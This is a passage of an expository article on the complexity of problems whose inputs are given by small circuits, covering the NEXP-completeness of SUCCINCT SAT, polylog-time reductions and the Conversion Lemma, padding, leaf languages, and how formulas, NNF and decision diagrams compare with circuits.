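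According to Gamard and colleagues, Galperin and Wigderson also conjectured that all nontrivial properties are NP-hard in this sense, given a good definition of "nontrivial". The definition must exclude properties such as having an even number of vertices, which can be read from the last digit of N. Gamard and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture for properties expressible in monadic second-order logic, whose formulas refer to vertices, edges and sets of vertices and can define connectedness, for example. Their condition uses the *cliquewidth* of a graph, which is the number of colours needed to assemble the graph from single vertices when each step may add edges only between whole colour classes. Trees have small cliquewidth, while large square grids have large cliquewidth. Testing such a property from a circuit is NP-hard or coNP-hard if, for some bound on the cliquewidth, infinitely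 many graphs within the bound have the property and infinitely many lack it.

Their proof enlarges the hub construction. In outline, it uses two fixed graphs, Ω and Y. Placing Ω beside any graph gives the combined graph the property, while a graph made up only of copies of Y never has it. For each input of D, the new graph contains a copy of Ω if D accepts the input and a copy of Y if it does not, so it has the property exactly when D is satisfiable. For some properties, adding Ω rules the property out instead, and the same construction then gives coNP-hardness.

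Without the condition on cliquewidth, the conjecture probably fails. Gamard and colleagues constructed a property that holds for infinitely many graphs and fails for infinitely many, but only for graphs of rare and irregular sizes. If satisfiability or its complement reduced to testing this property from a circuit, satisfiability would have a polynomial-time algorithm that works, for every k, on all input lengths from some ℓ to $\ell^k$. The lack of such a reduction would not make the test easy, and they do not know whether any such property has a polynomial-time test.

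### Equivalent problems whose succinct versions differ

Two problems are *polynomially equivalent* if each reduces to the other in polynomial time. Galperin and Wigderson found that the succinct versions of equivalent problems may not be equivalent. The following four questions, which are all in P when the input is the matrix, show how this happens.

| Question | With the circuit as input |
|---|---|
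| Does the graph have an edge? | NP-complete |
| Is the graph without edges? | coNP-complete |
| Is some vertex joined to all others? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is the graph connected? | PSPACE-complete |

PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains the second level of the polynomial hierarchy and lies inside EXP.

The third question has the form "there is a u such that for every v", so it is in Σ₂ᵖ. The hardness proof reduces from the problem of deciding, for a circuit D with two n-bit inputs x and y, whether some x makes D accept (x, y) for every y. The graph has a vertex 0x for each x and a vertex 1y for each y. Every two vertices that start with 0 are joined, no two that start with 1 are joined, and 0x is joined to 1y exactly when D accepts (x, y). Only a vertex 0x can be joined to all others, and it is exactly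 when D accepts (x, y) for every y.

Connectedness is harder still because the shortest path between two vertices may pass through exponentially many others, so listing the path may not give a short proof. The survey's abstract calls connectedness NP-complete for circuits, but the condition on t-critical graphs shows only that it is NP-hard. Gamard and colleagues cite a later proof by Balcázar, Lozano and Torán that connectedness is PSPACE-hard, so it is in NP only if NP = PSPACE.

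With matrices, the first two questions reduce to each other. The reduction scans the matrix and outputs two unjoined vertices if it finds an edge, or two joined vertices if it doesn't. This takes polynomial time, but every bit of the output depends on the entire matrix. When the input is a circuit, the matrix is exponentially longer than the input, so the reduction takes exponential time. Nobody has proved that the four classes in the table differ, but if NP ≠ coNP, there is no polynomial-time reduction between the succinct versions of the first two questions.

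### Reductions that read only a few bits

Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (1986), in *A note on succinct representations of graphs*, showed that NP-complete graph problems become NEXP-complete when circuits describe the graphs. Their proof requires the problem to be NP-complete under reductions so local that they still work when the input is exponentially long, which is a stronger condition than ordinary NP-completeness.

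A *polylog-time reduction* from problem A to problem B is a function f such that

- x is a yes-input of A exactly when f(x) is a yes-input of B, and
- an algorithm that can look up any single bit of x computes the i-th bit of f(x), given i, in at most $(\log |x|)^c$ steps for some constant c.

The algorithm can read at most $(\log |x|)^c$ bits of x in that many steps. If x has $2^{40}$ bits and c = 2, it can read at most 1,600 of them. If a circuit describes x, the algorithm can evaluate the circuit whenever it needs a bit of x. This turns a polylog-time reduction into a polynomial-time reduction between the succinct versions, a fact later known as the Conversion Lemma. Williams (2011), in *A Casual Tour Around a Circuit Complexity Bound*, therefore calls the reductions "ultra-efficient" and notes that the theorem applies to all known NP-complete problems.

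The reduction from 3-SAT to clique is of this kind. Suppose a circuit F takes a clause number and a position from 1 to 3, and returns the variable at that position and whether the clause negates it. The vertices of the new graph are the pairs (c, p) of a clause and a position. A second circuit decides whether an edge joins (c, p) and (c′, p′) by evaluating F on both pairs. It outputs 1 if c and c′ differ and the two literals do not contradict each other. This circuit needs only two copies of F and a few comparisons, even if the formula has $2^{40}$ clauses. The target clique size is the number of clauses, written in binary. So if the succinct version of 3-SAT is NEXP-hard, the succinct version of clique is too.

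*The Complexity of Homomorphism Reconstruction Revisited* (2026) credits the NEXP-completeness of succinct clique to Galperin and Wigderson, though the abstract of their paper announces only NP-hardness. The survey credits Papadimitriou and Yannakakis with this result and with the one for Hamiltonian path, the problem of finding a path that visits every vertex once. *A multi-prover interactive proof for NEXP sound against entangled provers* (2012) states that their work also covers 3-colorability, where the input is a circuit for a graph on $2^n$ vertices and the question is whether three colours are enough. The plan that assigns $2^{40}$ possible committees to three meeting rooms is an instance of this problem, with rooms as colours.

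To escape the blow-up, an NP-complete problem would need a hardness proof whose reduction makes single output bits depend on large parts of the input. According to the 2016 survey, this is difficult to arrange because the steps of a computation are local. Nobody had found an explicit example by then.

### Why SUCCINCT SAT is NEXP-complete

Polylog-time reductions carry hardness from one succinct problem to another, so the theorem needs an initial NEXP-complete problem. This is SUCCINCT SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula is satisfiable, given a circuit that computes the formula's bits. The proof below uses formulas with three entries per clause, so it also covers SUCCINCT 3-SAT.

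The problem is in NEXP, because a nondeterministic algorithm can write out the formula and guess an assignment. For hardness, take any problem in NEXP and an input x of n bits. Some program checks proofs for this problem in at most T = $2^m$ steps, where m is a polynomial in n. The reduction must turn x into a small circuit describing a formula that is satisfiable exactly when x has a valid proof.

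**The grid.** Let the program run on a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer. It has a row of cells that hold symbols, a head that stands at one cell at a time, and finitely many internal states. At each step, a fixed table determines what the machine does next from its state and the symbol under the head. The machine writes a symbol, changes its state and moves the head by at most one cell. The whole run fits into a grid with a row for each step and a column for each cell. Here are three steps of a machine that, in state a, replaces a 1 by a 0 and moves right:

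| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 1 (head, state a) | 1 | blank |
| Step 1 | 0 | 1 (head, state a) | blank |
| Step 2 | 0 | 0 | blank (head, state a) |

In T steps the head cannot get further than T cells from its start, so about T rows and T columns are enough.

Each entry of the grid depends only on the entry directly above it and that entry's left and right neighbours, because the head moves by at most one cell per step. Kabanets (2017), in *CMPT 407*, uses this to build a circuit called Step, which computes one entry from the three above it. The size of Step depends on the machine's transition table but not on x or T. One copy of Step for each entry reproduces the whole run.

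**From gates to clauses.** The formula has a variable for the output of every gate in every copy of Step. Three clauses force a variable z to equal x AND y:

(NOT z OR x), (NOT z OR y), (z OR NOT x OR NOT y).

An OR gate also takes three clauses, and a NOT gate takes two. Repeating a literal brings shorter clauses up to three literals. If Step has g gates, each entry of the grid needs at most 3g clauses.

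Further clauses fix the first row, setting its first n cells to the bits of x but letting the cells for the proof hold any bits. The last clauses require the final row to contain the accepting state in cell 1, where the machine stays after accepting. A satisfying assignment then consists of a proof and a complete record of a run that accepts it, so the formula is satisfiable exactly when x has a valid proof.

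The formula has on the order of $T^2 = 2^{2m}$ clauses, so a polynomial-time reduction cannot write it out and instead writes a small circuit that computes any clause from its number. The number consists of a row i, a column j and an index r from 1 to 3g. The circuit looks up r in the fixed list of clauses for a single copy of Step. It then attaches an address to each variable in that clause, which is (i, j) for gates of the same copy and (i − 1, j − 1), (i − 1, j) or (i − 1, j + 1) for the three entries above. Adding or subtracting 1 takes a number of gates proportional to m. Only the first row needs special treatment, because there the circuit looks up the bits of x, which it contains as constants.

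For an input of 100 bits and a program that runs for $2^{100}$ steps, the grid has about $2^{200}$ entries, but a clause number has only about 200 bits, plus a few for r. The circuit has polynomial size, and an algorithm can write it down in polynomial time, which completes the reduction. Adding a selector that picks out one bit of a clause turns this circuit into one for the formula as a string. According to *NEEXP in MIP\** (2019), Papadimitriou's textbook uses a circuit that can also take a variable and a number k and return the clause in which the variable appears for the k-th time.

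The same grid without a free proof describes an ordinary deterministic computation. Kabanets uses it to show that evaluating an exponentially large circuit, given by a small one, is EXP-complete. Maly notes that SUCCINCT TAUT, which asks whether a formula given by a circuit is true under every assignment, is coNEXP-complete. This follows from the SAT result, because a formula is true under every assignment exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable.

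### Shorter formulas and simpler circuits

The grid is wasteful, since each step changes at most two entries and copies the rest. In *Local reductions*, Jahanjou, Miles and Viola (2014) describe a shorter formula that keeps only a snapshot of each step. A snapshot contains the machine's state and the memory locations it is reading, and takes on the order of log T bits. The formula first checks that each snapshot leads to the next if the machine read its memory correctly. It then sorts the snapshots by memory location and, within each location, by time, so that comparing neighbours shows whether each read returned the value last written there. The formula has about T clauses, up to a power of log T, instead of $T^2$.

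They also simplified the circuit that produces the clauses, so that each output bit depends on only a constant number of digits of the clause number. The succinct versions of 3-SAT and 3-colorability therefore remain NEXP-complete even for such circuits, which cannot test whether two long numbers are equal.

Both problems, and others like them, are still common starting points for hardness proofs. For example, *Karp's NP-complete problems over first-order definable structures* (2026) reduces the succinct versions of 3-SAT and vertex cover (choosing k vertices that touch every edge) to versions in which logical formulas define the instances.

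### Wagner's comparison of four languages

Circuits are one of several ways to describe a large set briefly. *The complexity of combinatorial problems with succinct input representation* (Wagner, 1986) compares four languages for describing finite sets of natural numbers. Two of them use a boolean circuit or a boolean formula to test a number's binary digits. A formula is a circuit in which each gate's output feeds at most one other gate. Another language, integer expressions, builds sets from single numbers by union and addition.

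The fourth, the general hierarchical input language, described the rectangles in chip designs. A description is a sequence of definitions, each of which can take the union of two earlier sets or shift one by a fixed amount. Starting with $E_0 = \{0\}$, the rule $E_{i+1} = E_i \cup (E_i + 2^i)$ produces all integers from 0 to 1,048,575 after 20 rounds.

| Question | Integer expressions and hierarchical descriptions | Boolean formulas | Circuits |
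|---|---|---|---|
| Is a given number in the set? | NP-complete | logarithmic memory | P-complete |
| Is the set non-empty? | logarithmic memory | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Do two sets overlap? | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Is one set contained in another? | Π₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Does the set have at least k elements? | C·NP-complete | PP-complete | PP-complete |

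An algorithm uses logarithmic memory if it needs only about log n bits of working memory on an input of length n. P-complete problems are the hardest in P, meaning that every problem in P reduces to them with logarithmic memory. PP contains the problems that ask whether at least k short strings pass a polynomial-time check. In C·NP, the check on each string may be an NP question, as the membership test is here.

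The first two rows show that the expression languages and the circuit languages are incomparable unless P = NP. If a polynomial-time algorithm could translate every integer expression into a circuit for the same set, we could decide whether a number belongs to the set by evaluating the circuit on it, so an NP-complete problem would be in P. A translation from circuits to integer expressions would also put an NP-complete problem in P, since it would reveal whether the circuit accepts anything. Both arguments also work with formulas in place of circuits, and with hierarchical descriptions in place of integer expressions.

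In each pair, at least one form can be translated into the other. Every formula is a circuit. To translate a sum A + B of integer expressions into a hierarchical description, we define A once and replace each number b in the description of B with A shifted by b. For example, A + {3, 5} becomes the union of A + 3 and A + 5. The description stays short because later definitions can refer to A by name.

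Wagner's questions are about the sets themselves, and most of them are easy when the sets are written out. In 2016, the survey listed it as an open question whether NP-complete problems also become NEXP-complete when their inputs are encoded as integer expressions or hierarchical descriptions instead of circuits.

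## A general rule for exponential blow-up, 1989 to 1999

Papadimitriou and Yannakakis proved their theorem for graphs, but local reductions also exist between problems that don't involve graphs. In 1989 Lozano and Balcázar still studied graph properties, and they proved matching upper and lower bounds for most of them. Maly credits Balcázar, Lozano and Torán (1992) with the step to arbitrary problems. Their circuits can compute the bits of any binary string, whether it represents a graph, a formula or a family of sets. Two general results, the Conversion Lemma and a padding argument that turns hardness for NP into hardness for NEXP, then replace many separate proofs.

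### The definition of a polylog-time reduction

A string that a circuit represents has a definite length, so a polylog-time reduction between such strings must also show where its output ends. Maly adopts a definition that covers this from Murray and Williams (2017), *On the (Non) NP-Hardness of Computing Circuit Complexity*. The reduction is an algorithm R that takes a string x and a position i, written in up to $2c\log_2|x|$ binary digits, and runs in $O((\log |x|)^k)$ steps, where c and k are constants. It outputs the i-th bit of the new string, or an end marker ★ if i is greater than the length of that string, which is at most $|x|^c + c$.

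R can find |x| itself. It tries positions 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on until one is past the end of x, then finds the exact end by binary search. For a string of $2^{100}$ bits this takes about 200 lookups.

Balcázar, Lozano and Torán used a stricter version, the logtime reduction, which allows only a constant multiple of log |x| steps. *Sequential Relational Decomposition* (2019) points out that composing two logtime reductions need not give a logtime reduction. The second may look up about log n bits of its input, and the first needs about log n steps to compute each bit, for a total of about $(\log n)^2$ steps. Polylog-time reductions do not have this problem, because a product of powers of log n is again a power of log n.

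### The Conversion Lemma

The lemma states that if A reduces to B in polylog time, then the succinct version of A reduces to the succinct version of B in polynomial time.

Let R be the polylog-time reduction, and let C be a circuit with p inputs and s gates that represents a string w. We have to construct a circuit for R(w) in time polynomial in the size of C.

1. Find |w| by binary search on the length output of C, which takes about p evaluations. Since |w| ≤ $2^p$, the logarithm of |w| is at most p, so R stops within T steps, where T is a constant multiple of $p^k$.
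2. Unroll the run of R into a grid with a row for each step, as in the proof for SUCCINCT SAT. The digits of the position i are the inputs of the new circuit. Wherever R looks up a bit of w, put a request gate, which takes the p digits of an address and outputs the bit at that address.
3. Replace every request gate with a copy of C. The address goes into the inputs of the copy, and the bit output of the copy goes into the next row of the grid. The length output shows whether the address lies beyond the end of w.
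4. Let the new length output be 0 if R ends with ★ and 1 otherwise, and let the new bit output be the bit that R computes.

An address may depend on the answers to earlier requests, but the wires run only from earlier rows to later ones, so they never form a cycle. The finished circuit represents the output of R on w, which is a yes-input of B exactly when w is a yes-input of A. The circuit contains at most T copies of C and about $T^2$ copies of a fixed circuit for one entry of the grid, so its size is polynomial.

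Suppose w has $2^{100}$ bits, C has 500 gates, and R makes 10,000 requests, which is $(\log_2|w|)^2$. The copies of C then take 10,000 × 500 = 5 million gates. The grid can be far larger. If R writes a new 100-bit address for every request, it runs for about a million steps, and a grid with a million rows and a million columns has $10^{12}$ entries. That is still far smaller than w, which has about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ bits. With c = 2, the new circuit has 400 inputs, and the string it represents may have about $2^{200}$ bits. Textbook reductions, such as the one from 3-SAT to clique, make far fewer requests.

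The lemma also works along a chain of reductions, because polynomial-time reductions compose. *Sequential Relational Decomposition* reduces SAT to set cover through clique and vertex cover. Set cover is the problem of deciding whether some k sets in a family together contain every object of the ground set. It is usually encoded as a matrix with a row for each object, a column for each set, and a 1 where the set contains the object. Every reduction in the chain is local, so set cover is NEXP-hard when a circuit computes the matrix. The paper's own problem is to decide, given a table of the outputs allowed for each input, whether every input can reach an allowed output through one of k intermediate values. Each value must lead only to outputs that are allowed for all the inputs sent to it. If the inputs are the objects and the outputs are the sets, this is set cover with the same matrix, so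 the last reduction copies its input unchanged.

### Padding

The Conversion Lemma needs a hard succinct problem to start from, such as SUCCINCT SAT. Balcázar, Lozano and Torán also proved, without relying on a particular starting problem, that if B is NP-hard under logtime reductions, its succinct version is NEXP-hard under polynomial-time reductions. The proof below also works for polylog-time reductions.

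For any problem L in NEXP, an algorithm can check proofs in $2^{n^k}$ steps on inputs of length n, for some constant k. Appending a 1 and then zeros to every input x, up to a total length of $2^{n^k}$, gives a padded problem L′ that is in NP, as in the proof that P = NP would imply EXP = NEXP. By assumption, L′ therefore reduces to B in polylog time, and by the Conversion Lemma, the succinct version of L′ reduces to the succinct version of B in polynomial time.

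The last step is to reduce L to the succinct version of L′, which only requires a small circuit for the padded string. This circuit returns a bit of x at each of the first n positions, 1 at the next, and 0 everywhere else. For n = 100 and a padded length of $2^{100}$, it has 100 inputs and a few hundred gates, with the bits of x built in as constants. An algorithm can write down the circuit in polynomial time, which completes the proof.

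The only property of NP and NEXP that the proof needs is that padding moves problems from the larger class into the smaller one. The same holds for other pairs of classes:

| If B is hard under polylog-time reductions for | then its succinct version is hard for |
|---|---|
| problems solvable with logarithmic memory | PSPACE |
| P | EXP |
| NP | NEXP |
| coNP | coNEXP |
| Π₂ᵖ | Π₂ᴱ |

Connectedness is an example of the first row, since an algorithm can test it with logarithmic memory and its succinct version is PSPACE-complete. *The complexity gap in the static analysis of cache accesses* (2022) has an example of the second row. It takes the standard reductions that prove circuit evaluation P-complete and applies them to machines that run for exponential time. This gives another proof that evaluating a circuit described by a smaller one is EXP-complete, and the proof also covers circuits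 without NOT gates.

For the third row, Murray and Williams list SAT, vertex cover, independent set, Hamiltonian path and 3-colorability as NP-complete under polylog-time reductions. They add that almost all known NP-completeness proofs are similarly local.

### How far easy problems blow up

Many problems in P are not hard for any of the classes in the table, and their succinct versions can lie almost anywhere between P and EXP. In 1995 Veith used *leaf languages* to describe exactly where each one lies.

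Some polynomial-time algorithms take an input x, guess m bits, and output 0 or 1. The outputs for all $2^m$ guesses, in order, form the leaf string of x. A problem B is in the leaf language class of a problem A if, for some such algorithm, the leaf string of x is a yes-input of A exactly when x is a yes-input of B. If the yes-inputs of A are the strings with at least one 1, this class is NP, because a 1 in the leaf string means that some guess succeeded.

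Veith (1995), in *Succinct Representation and Leaf Languages*, proved that the succinct version of A is complete for the leaf language class of A. If we consider only strings whose length is a power of two, we can unroll the guessing algorithm for a fixed x into a circuit with m inputs whose truth table is the leaf string. This reduces every problem in the class to the succinct version of A. Conversely, an algorithm that receives a circuit, guesses an input and outputs the circuit's value on it has the truth table as its leaf string, so the succinct version is in the class. Borchert and Lozano (1996), in *Succinct Circuit Representations and Leaf Language Classes Are Basically the Same Concept*, also connected the two notions.

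One pass over the written-out string answers each of these questions:

| Question about the string | Succinct version is complete for |
|---|---|
| Is the first bit 1? | P |
| Is there a 1? | NP |
| Are all bits 1? | coNP |
| Is the number of 1s odd? | ⊕P |
| Are at least half of the bits 1? | PP |

The class ⊕P contains the problems that ask whether an odd number of short strings pass a polynomial-time check.

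Parfenov and Vyalyi (2026), in *On the Complexity of Recurrence Evaluation*, used the last two rows to prove that finding the winner of a game can be hard. A token starts at the point (0, 0, 0), and two players take turns lowering one of its coordinates by 1. The game stops after T moves, and a table lists the winner for each of the (T+1)(T+2)/2 end points. If the table is written out, we can find the winner in polynomial time by working backwards from the end points. If a circuit computes the table, finding the winner is PP-hard and ⊕P-hard.

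The proof is a logtime reduction from a counting problem. The input is two n-bit strings, u and v, and the answer is yes if bit number k of u is 1, where k is the number of 1s in v. Majority and parity are both special cases, each with a suitable u. The reduction draws a pattern of line segments on the table of end points. As the evaluation moves backwards through the game, one segment in each row of the pattern outlasts the others, and its column equals the number of 1s read so far. Whether a given entry of the table belongs to the pattern depends on at most one bit of u or v. Multiplying long numbers would take too many steps, so the reduction pads the table until both sides are powers of two. The two halves of a position's binary digits then give its row and column.

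Parfenov and Vyalyi do not know whether the game with a written-out table is P-complete. If it were P-complete under polylog-time reductions, the succinct version would be EXP-complete by the second row of the padding table.

### Succinct versions of quantified satisfiability

An input of Π₂-SAT is a formula with x-variables and y-variables, and the question is whether, for every assignment to the x-variables, some assignment to the y-variables makes the formula true. For example, (x OR y) AND (NOT x OR NOT y) is a yes-input, because y can always be the opposite of x. Π₂-SAT is the standard complete problem for Π₂ᵖ. Its succinct version should therefore be complete for Π₂ᴱ, but in 2022 Maly knew of no proof that it is even hard for that class.

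The grid gives a reduction from any problem in Π₂ᴱ. On input z, the answer to such a problem is yes exactly when for every string u of $2^m$ bits there is a string v of $2^m$ bits such that a certain program accepts z, u and v within exponentially many steps. The reduction builds the formula for this program's run as in the proof for SUCCINCT SAT, with z, u and v next to each other in the first row. The bits of u are the x-variables, and the bits of v and the outputs of the gates are the y-variables. The gates can be y-variables because the clauses leave only one possible value for each gate once u and v are fixed. The formula is therefore a yes-input exactly when every u has a suitable v.

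The circuit that describes this formula is the one for SUCCINCT SAT, except that it also outputs whether a variable is an x-variable, by checking whether the variable's address lies in the first row, within the columns for u. This proves that the succinct version of Π₂-SAT is Π₂ᴱ-hard. It is also in Π₂ᴱ, because an algorithm can write out the formula in exponential time and the two assignments are exponentially long, so it is **Π₂ᴱ-complete**. In terms of the padding table, the grid construction proves that Π₂-SAT is Π₂ᵖ-hard under polylog-time reductions, because the clauses stay just as local with a second kind of variable.

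Veith's theorem comes close to this statement. It shows that the succinct version of Π₂-SAT is complete for the leaf language class of Π₂-SAT, but it does not determine which class that is. The grid shows that this class is Π₂ᴱ. An algorithm that guesses a position in the grid formula and outputs the bit there has the whole formula as its leaf string.

Π₂ᴱ belongs to the weak exponential hierarchy, which *Second Order Logic and the Weak Exponential Hierarchies* (Gottlob, Leone and Veith, 1995) relates to logic. Kontinen and Virtema found complete problems for the levels of the exponential hierarchy among quantified formulas that specify which variables each variable may depend on. A variable that depends on 100 others is a function with one value for each of their $2^{100}$ assignments, so a short formula of this kind can also quantify over exponentially long strings.

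### Projections and repeated blow-up

The Conversion Lemma turns a polylog-time reduction into a polynomial-time one. Applying the lemma again would require a polylog-time reduction, so we cannot simply repeat the argument for circuits that describe circuits that describe formulas.

Veith removed this obstacle with *projections*, which are more restricted than polylog-time reductions. In a projection, every output bit is either a constant or a copy of one input bit, possibly flipped. A fast algorithm determines which from the output bit's position alone. A monotone projection never flips a bit. Veith proved that the succinct versions are complete even under monotone projections.

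The padding argument suggests why this is possible. In the circuit for a padded string, the wiring depends only on the length of x, and the bits of x appear as constants. Adding the unrolled reduction and copying the circuit 10,000 times does not change this. In the description of the final circuit, every bit is either the same for all x of that length or a copy of one bit of x. If the layout is regular enough, a fast algorithm can also determine which of the two a given bit is.

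Since projections are polylog-time reductions, the rule now applies to its own results. For example, a small circuit can compute the description of a second circuit that is too large to write down, and the second circuit can compute the bits of a formula. Satisfiability for formulas encoded this way is complete for nondeterministic doubly exponential time. Each further layer of circuits adds another exponential. Maly mentions stronger versions of the Conversion Lemma, including one that Veith published in 1998, but he needs only the 1992 version because he applies it once.

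### Reductions that read the whole input

The rule doesn't apply to reductions that aren't local, such as the one that scans a whole matrix for an edge. Another example is the reduction from parity to the question "is the first bit 1?", which computes the parity and outputs it as a single bit. If this reduction carried over to succinct versions, every problem in ⊕P would have a polynomial-time algorithm.

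Murray and Williams found the same defect in the well-known proof that partition is NP-complete, which uses a reduction from subset sum. Subset sum is the problem of deciding whether some of the given numbers add up to a target t, and partition is the problem of splitting a list of numbers into two parts with equal sums. If the given numbers add up to S, the reduction adds 2S − t and S + t to the list. The new total is 4S, so each part must add up to 2S. The two new numbers are too large to be in the same part, so the part containing 2S − t must also contain original numbers that add up to t. The reduction must add up all the original numbers to compute either new number. When a circuit encodes exponentially many numbers, even the last bit of S is ⊕P-hard to compute.

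Partition may still be subject to the blow-up, because another reduction may be local. A reduction from 3-SAT that writes its numbers in base 32 avoids the sum. Each number has one digit for every variable and one for every clause, and each clause has exactly three literals, which may repeat.

| Numbers | Digit for a variable | Digit for a clause |
|---|---|---|
| One for each variable and one for its negation | 1 for its own variable, 0 for others; total 2 | how often the clause contains it; total 3 |
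| Two fillers for each clause | 0 | 1 and 2 for its own clause, 0 for others; total 3 |
| First balancing number | 3 | 8 |
| Second balancing number | 3 | 10 |
| All together | 8 | 24 |

The digit totals stay below 32, so no addition carries, and each part must have a 4 in every variable's digit and a 12 in every clause's digit. The two balancing numbers must be in different parts, since 3 + 3 exceeds 4. The part with the first balancing number needs another 1 for each variable, so it contains either the variable or its negation, and these choices form an assignment. It also needs another 4 for each clause. The fillers supply at most 3, so the assignment must make at least one entry of the clause true, and the fillers can then supply the rest. The list therefore has an equal split exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

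The digits of the balancing numbers are the same for every formula, and computing any remaining digit requires reading at most one clause. The reduction is therefore polylog-time, so the succinct version of partition is NEXP-complete.

### An NP-hard problem that may escape

The minimum circuit size problem, which Murray and Williams study, is a better candidate for an exception. Given a truth table and a number k, the task is to decide whether some circuit with at most k gates computes the table. The problem is in NP because such a circuit is a short proof that the answer is yes, but in 2017 nobody knew whether it is NP-complete.

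The succinct version of the minimum circuit size problem is much easier than NEXP-complete problems. Its input is a circuit that computes the truth table, so if k is larger than the size of that circuit plus a small overhead, the answer is yes. Otherwise k is small, and deciding whether some circuit with at most k gates agrees with the given one at every position is in Σ₂ᵖ. Dhiraj Holden and Chris Umans observed that if SAT reduced to the minimum circuit size problem in polylog time, the Conversion Lemma would therefore put all of NEXP into Σ₂ᵖ.

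Murray and Williams proved a stronger result without any assumption. Not even parity can be reduced to this problem by a reduction that computes each output bit in $n^\delta$ steps, for any δ < 1/2. Their proof starts from the mechanism behind the Conversion Lemma. A very local reduction, given an input with a short description, can produce only truth tables with small circuits. They also showed that an ordinary NP-hardness proof is hard to find because it would imply that EXP differs from ZPP, the class of problems that randomized algorithms solve without error in expected polynomial time. Proving that separation is a major open problem.

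The variant in which the truth table leaves some values open is in NP and is NP-hard under randomized reductions. Its succinct version is in Σ₂ᵖ by the same argument as for the original problem, because the gaps can be filled in any way, including by the circuit in the input. The succinct version is therefore not NEXP-complete unless NEXP is contained in Σ₂ᵖ. This is possible because randomized reductions use random strings, which almost never have small circuits, whereas a polylog-time reduction always turns a string with a small circuit into another one.

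## Propositional formulas and knowledge-compilation languages as circuits

The blow-up theorems apply to inputs described by arbitrary circuits. Statutes and election rules are usually expressed in narrower languages, such as propositional formulas or decision diagrams. Some of these languages are as powerful as circuits. Others make some questions about a description easy, but other questions about it still take exponential time.

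### What it means to simulate a language

Here, a *language* is any set of descriptions that each define a boolean function, and through it a family of sets. Circuits *simulate* a language if a polynomial-time algorithm turns every description into a circuit that computes the same function. Because the function is unchanged, the translation works for both membership and list encodings. In a list encoding, the algorithm translates the length output and the bit output separately.

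The town's statute is the propositional formula

$(x_1 \lor x_2) \land \lnot(x_3 \land x_4)$,

where ∨, ∧ and ¬ mean OR, AND and NOT. Turning each of its four connectives into a gate gives the four-gate circuit from the first section. In general, a formula with m connectives becomes a tree-shaped circuit with m gates.

Converting a circuit back into a formula can make it much larger, because a formula is a tree and each gate can pass its output to only one other gate. For example, a circuit can recognize committees with an odd number of members by going through the 40 candidates and updating the parity p at each candidate x to (p AND NOT x) OR (NOT p AND x). Every step uses p twice, so if we write this circuit out as a formula, $x_1$ appears $2^{39}$ times, or about 550 billion. A better formula for parity repeatedly splits the candidates into halves and has only 1,792 literals (variables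 or negated variables). Whether every circuit has an equivalent formula of polynomial size has been an open question for decades. Das and colleagues call an exponential gap between circuits and formulas well known, but the classical lower bounds for formulas are only about cubic.

A description in *negation normal form* (NNF) is a circuit of AND and OR gates whose inputs are literals (variables or their negations). The statute can be written in NNF as $(x_1 \lor x_2) \land (\lnot x_3 \lor \lnot x_4)$. An NNF needs no translation because it is already a circuit.

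A *binary decision diagram*, or BDD, consists of nodes that each test one variable and have one exit for 0 and one for 1. Starting at the first node, we follow the exits until we arrive at "accept" or "reject". Each node becomes a small selector, (x AND α) OR (NOT x AND β), where α and β are the outputs of the selectors at its two exits. Four nodes are enough for the statute:

| Node | Tests | Exit for 0 | Exit for 1 | Selector, simplified |
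|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $x_1$ | B | C | ($x_1$ AND C) OR (NOT $x_1$ AND B) |
| B | $x_2$ | reject | C | $x_2$ AND C |
| C | $x_3$ | accept | D | ($x_3$ AND D) OR NOT $x_3$ |
| D | $x_4$ | accept | reject | NOT $x_4$ |

The committee {2, 3, 7} passes through A, B, C and D and ends at "accept", while {1, 3, 4} goes from A to C to D and ends at "reject". A selector has at most four gates, so a diagram with N nodes becomes a circuit with at most 4N gates. Two exits lead to C, so the gate for C feeds two others and the circuit is not a tree.

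### Every circuit as an NNF

NNF also simulates circuits. The translation gives each gate g a partner that computes the opposite of g:

- if g = a AND b, its partner is (partner of a) OR (partner of b);
- if g = a OR b, its partner is (partner of a) AND (partner of b);
- if g = NOT a, then g is the partner of a, and the partner of g is a itself.

The partner of a variable is its negation. NOT gates disappear, and every AND or OR gate becomes two gates, so a circuit with s AND and OR gates becomes an NNF with at most 2s of them.

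In the statute's circuit, $g_1$ is $x_1$ OR $x_2$, and its partner is (NOT $x_1$) AND (NOT $x_2$). Gate $g_2$ is $x_3$ AND $x_4$, and its partner is (NOT $x_3$) OR (NOT $x_4$). Gate $g_3$ is NOT $g_2$, so it equals the partner of $g_2$. The output $g_4$ is $g_1$ AND the partner of $g_2$, which is the NNF given above. The three gates that the output doesn't use form an NNF for the inadmissible committees.

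NNF and circuits are interchangeable up to a factor of two in size, so theorems about circuits, including the NEXP-completeness of SUCCINCT SAT, also hold for NNF.

BDDs lie between formulas and circuits. Čepek and Glišić (2024), in *Boolean Nearest Neighbor Language in the Knowledge Compilation Map*, recall that a formula with negations only at the variables has a BDD of linear size. Each literal becomes a single node. For an AND, we redirect the "accept" exits of the first diagram to the start of the second, and for an OR we redirect the "reject" exits. The statute's NNF has four literals, so this method produces the four nodes in the table. The method would not work for every circuit, because a gate that feeds two others would need different exits for each, and so a separate copy.

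### Which way results travel

If circuits simulate a language L, then translating L into circuits gives a polynomial-time reduction from any question about families described in L to the same question about families described by circuits. An upper bound for circuits therefore also holds for L. For example, 3-SAT is in NEXP when a circuit describes the clauses, so it is also in NEXP when a formula or a BDD does. Conversely, a problem that is hard for L is also hard for circuits.

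A hardness result for circuits does not automatically hold for L. Deciding whether a graph has an edge is NP-complete when the graph is given as a circuit, but takes constant time when it is given as an *ordered* BDD (OBDD), in which every path tests the variables in the same order. For each variable order, every function has a unique smallest OBDD, and for the graph without edges it is the single node "reject".

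The hardness proof for this question does not carry over to OBDDs, because it turns an arbitrary circuit D into a circuit for a graph, and an OBDD for that graph can be exponentially larger than D. Integer multiplication, for example, has small circuits, but some of its output bits need exponentially large OBDDs (*On Symbolic Representations of Maximum Matchings*, 2010). Proving a problem hard for a representation language L requires showing that the hard inputs have short descriptions in L, or finding another reduction.

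### The knowledge compilation map

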